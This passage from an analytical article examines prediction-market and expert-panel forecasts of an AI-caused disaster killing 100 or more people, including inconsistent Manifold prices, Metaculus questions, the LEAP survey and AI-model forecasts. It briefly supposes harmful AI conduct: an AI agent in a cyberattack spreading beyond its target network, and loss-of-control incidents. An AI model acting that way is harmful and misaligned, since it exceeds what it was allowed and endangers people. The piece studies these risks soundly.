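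ScroogeMcDuck's running total avoids the first problem, which makes a Yes easier. The 2035 market excludes diffuse, long-term effects unless an investigation ties a specific number of deaths mainly to one system. Such an investigation would help on any of these questions, because a person who is already suicidal may talk to a chatbot without the chatbot causing their death. No official body appears to have attributed 100 suicides to one chatbot.

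### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

CyberScoop wrote in November that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Under Eterevsky's criteria, an attack could qualify through damage alone, but only if it would have been impossible without AI. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, rather than new. Eterevsky also would not add together the damage from separate attacks.

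Metaculus would exclude an attack in which the AI did what its attacker wanted, however much damage it caused. An attack in which the agent spread far beyond its target network would more plausibly count as a malfunction. ScroogeMcDuck would count neither attack unless people died.

Losses from a cyberattack can take months to estimate, so traders may dispute the amount as well as the cause. With mass deaths, the cause is often harder to establish than the number killed. Death counts from the Minab strike had passed 100 within days, but nearly nine months later the Pentagon had not published the findings that might show whether the strike would have happened without Maven.

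## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

The probabilities show roughly what small groups of interested people believed, mostly in 2025, but they cannot support a precise estimate. Some Manifold prices contradict each other, and very few forecasts of this kind have reached their deadlines. In 2026 a panel of AI experts gave a much lower probability for a similar disaster, and the different damage thresholds explain only part of the gap.

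### Contradictory prices

Eterevsky's market on Manifold has a deadline every year, so anyone can check its prices against each other. If *a* is the price for one deadline and *b* is the price for the deadline a year later, the yearly chance for the year in between is

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

Each yearly chance is the probability that the first incident falls in that year, divided by the probability that none has happened before. The April 2025 figures jump oddly from 4% in 2029 (0.02 / 0.47) to 36% in 2030 (0.16 / 0.45) because the cumulative prices were 53% for "2028 or earlier", 55% for 2029 and 71% for 2030.

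| Year | Yearly chance, April 2025 prices | Yearly chance, October 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% | 18% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 15% | 16% |
| 2029 | 4% | 17% |
| 2030 | 36% | 24% |

Rounding does not explain why 2029 would be much safer than 2028, since it could only put the 2029 figure between about 2% and 6%. Some traders may have expected 2030 to be unusually dangerous, perhaps because they thought the first general AI would arrive then, but that does not explain the difference between 2028 and 2029 either.

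Thin trading is a more likely cause. By April, 70 people had traded a total of 3,843 mana across all six deadlines, less than four new users would get from Manifold's sign-up offer of 1,000 mana each. The total on Manifold in July was only about 100 mana higher. If the risk had been the same in 2029 as in 2030, the April price for "2029 or earlier" would have been about 63%. The price on Manifold reached 62% by late October, so a little trading was enough to correct most of the error.

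ScroogeMcDuck's markets with a 2029 deadline had a plainer error. In early 2025 they gave a 56% chance of a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths but only 55% for at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so the first probability should never be higher than the second. The error is probably much bigger than one point, because the series that runs to 2040 gave 36% for at least 10,000 deaths and 60% for at least 1,000.

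### Why traders leave errors alone

A trader could have made a nearly risk-free profit from ScroogeMcDuck's prices. A Yes share on 1,000 deaths cost 0.55 mana and a No share on 10,000 deaths cost 0.44, or 0.99 in total. At least one would pay a full mana unless a market resolved N/A. But the guaranteed profit was only about 1% over nearly four years, and even a small purchase might have moved the prices enough to remove it.

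The error in Eterevsky's market was only slightly more profitable to correct. A trader who bought "2029 or earlier" at 55% and believed the true probability was 63% would expect a return of about 15%, or 3% a year if they held the shares until the end of 2029. A market that closes next month can offer the same return far sooner.

In *The curve of AI death*, ScroogeMcDuck wrote that markets on human extinction "trade more like opinion polls", partly because traders can earn higher yearly returns elsewhere. Traders who correctly bet on Yes would also be dead and unable to collect. He created his series of death tolls to reduce this second problem, and a disaster with 100 deaths avoids it almost completely, but traders still face a long wait for their money.

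Metaculus users do not have to tie up a stake, so they lose nothing when a deadline is distant. That is a good reason to prefer the Metaculus figures where the two sites have similar questions. However, forecasters may not keep their estimates up to date, and some of the samples are small. In autumn 2025, the community prediction for a US blackout due to a cyberattack on AI systems was 9% with 44 forecasters on one Metaculus page and 11% with 45 on another.

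Traders on Manifold also have to predict how a question's creator will judge the evidence, so someone who knows a lot about AI accidents could still lose money by misjudging the creator. On *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, one trader argued that AI's role in an incident is never "direct and unambiguous", and that the outcome would reveal more about the person resolving the question than about AI. The creator replied that official confirmation of AI's direct involvement would be enough, and that nobody would have to prove the incident was impossible without AI. Eterevsky, however, requires something close to that proof.

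### The few questions that have closed

Two related Metaculus questions have resolved, both as No. The first, by dschwarz and will_aldred, was whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion to an AI cyberattack before 2025. Its 84 forecasters gave this a 0.5% chance. The second was whether a major cyberattack that used large language models in an important way would happen before 2025, and its 132 forecasters gave this a 0.4% chance.

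These forecasts were right, but they were easy to make. The percentages appear to be the last predictions before the questions closed, when little time was left for an attack. Both questions opened in 2023, so even the earliest forecasts covered less than two years.

Two No results are also weak evidence of whether the risk was low or much higher. If each event had a 0.5% chance, both questions would resolve No 99% of the time. If each had a 20% chance and the two were independent, both would still resolve No 64% of the time, so the results are only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk. They are even weaker evidence of whether 80% is a sensible forecast for a malfunction before 2032.

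A search found no account of how Eterevsky's "2025 or earlier" option or the 2025 incidents market resolved, so neither can yet be added to this record. In April, 20 traders on the incidents market gave an 83% chance to a fatal accident involving a self-driving vehicle with a driver present, and 43% to a death due to an AI medical system. Each of those options required only one death. Accurate forecasts on them would show that traders can anticipate common accidents over eight months, which is a different skill from estimating the chance of a rare disaster over several years.

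Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, so it is weak evidence about a market with six traders and a distant deadline.

### The expert panel's lower figure

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026 was one round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median probability of an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35% among members of the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

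Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031. This is conditional on the event happening at all, so the chance by 2031 is much lower than 25%:

- Experts: 0.25 × 0.62 ≈ 16%
- Superforecasters: 0.25 × 0.70 ≈ 18%

Multiplying two medians gives only an approximation, because the person with the median probability may not have given the median date. If "by 2031" means by the end of that year and the yearly chance is constant, the figures for an incident before 2030 would be about 10% and 12%.

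Any event that kills 100 people also kills 50, so the panel's answers put an upper limit on its estimate for 100 deaths, under its own definition of "AI-driven". The estimate for deaths alone could be well below that limit, because some events could do $100 billion of damage without killing 50 people. These include some of the AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks that forecasters mentioned most often as causes. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

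The definition matters a great deal, because the panel answered about three months after the Minab strike, which killed well over 50 people. Their median was not close to 100%, so either the question covered only later events or most of the experts did not think AI was responsible enough for the strike to count.

### Does the damage threshold explain the gap?

Metaculus users gave an 80% chance of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, about five times the experts' figure for almost the same period. The lower damage threshold must explain some of the gap, since the experts' threshold was 100 times higher. A software failure can easily cost more than $1 billion, as the CrowdStrike outage did.

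But this is not the whole explanation, because Metaculus users gave a 40% probability to the question with the higher thresholds, 1,000 deaths and $200 billion. Both thresholds are above the panel's, so the probability should be lower than the panel's 16% to 18%.

This also limits how much of the gap the thresholds can explain. Any event that meets the higher Metaculus thresholds also meets the panel's, so Metaculus users who accept the panel's definition of "AI-driven" should give its event a probability of at least 40%. The difference in thresholds could then account for at most 40 of the roughly 63 points between 80% and the panel's figure, leaving at least 22 points.

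Different rules on misuse probably do not explain the rest of the gap between the Metaculus and panel figures. The Metaculus questions require a malfunction, while some panel members were thinking of deliberate weaponization. The narrower set of causes should make the Metaculus figure lower than the panel's, but it is higher. The panel may have applied a stricter test of how much AI contributed, but its published summary does not give enough detail to check.

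The 500-death market on Manifold gives 21%, which is also higher than the panel's figure, even though it requires ten times as many deaths as the panel's question and allows about four fewer years. Its six traders are a poor sample, but the market has no alternative damage threshold that could have raised their estimate.

Lowering the damage threshold does not always produce a very high price. Manifold's price for a $100 million loss-of-control incident in 2026 is 25%, not far above the 18% that Eterevsky's October prices imply for a $1 billion incident in the same year. The comparison is rough because the two questions cover different kinds of incident. Carlini's question on Manifold stood at only 15% for $1 billion or more.

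The high probabilities on Metaculus and Manifold are probably due in part to who forecasts there. Users choose which questions to answer, and those who worry about AI disasters may be more likely to choose these. The probabilities do not seem to be high because non-experts generally expect disaster, since the panel's public respondents were less worried than its experts.

### Could the experts be too optimistic?

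The panel's experts also disagreed a lot, so a median of 62% does not mean that most of them have a similar view of the risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Another group of experts, in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave higher probabilities for what looks like a more extreme outcome. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results. The forecasts covered 2025 to 2030, and the highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

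If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85.

The risks overlap, so the real total should be lower, but if the estimates are consistent it cannot be below 21.5%, which is still above the LEAP experts' 16%. The MIT definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage, but also intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. An expert could expect one of those harms without expecting anyone to die, so the MIT figures do not show that LEAP's estimate for deaths is too low.

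A stronger reason to doubt LEAP is that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). These are famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and AI has since solved one. LEAP's experts had earlier given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. That forecast was not wrong, but AI solved one about a year into the fifteen-year period.

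Faster AI progress may bring more accidents. LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The effect on the risk of a disaster with 100 deaths is less clear, because a fairly ordinary system could cause one if used in a dangerous place. Metaculus and Manifold users may have underestimated progress too. Correcting for that could raise their probabilities as well as the panel's, so the forecasts would not necessarily move closer together.

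### Forecasts by AI models

AI models now forecast these risks too. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard updated weekly. Each model searches the web, chooses which sources to read, and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

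AIRO publishes the median of the answers from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity as 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. LEAP's experts gave lower probabilities on a similar question, 0.3% and 2%, and the difference was larger for the longer period.

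The launch announcement gives no probability for anything close to 100 deaths. AIRO does forecast smaller harms, but it lets damage count in place of deaths and treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage. That is $2.2 million per death, compared with Eterevsky's $10 million. At AIRO's rate, $220 million of damage would count as much as 100 deaths. These forecasts also cover the cumulative harm from many incidents, so they would not give the probability of a single disaster.

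The models' record on ordinary questions is good. One matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, in July 2026. Alexander warns that researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to less conventional questions. When the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them. AIRO also publishes conditional forecasts, including an estimate that the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high if AI capabilities grew faster than expected over the next six months.

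Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. Newer models agreed even more closely. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes that taking a median would not remove.

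AIRO's four models disagree on some questions. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so replacing one model could noticeably change the published figure even without any new events.
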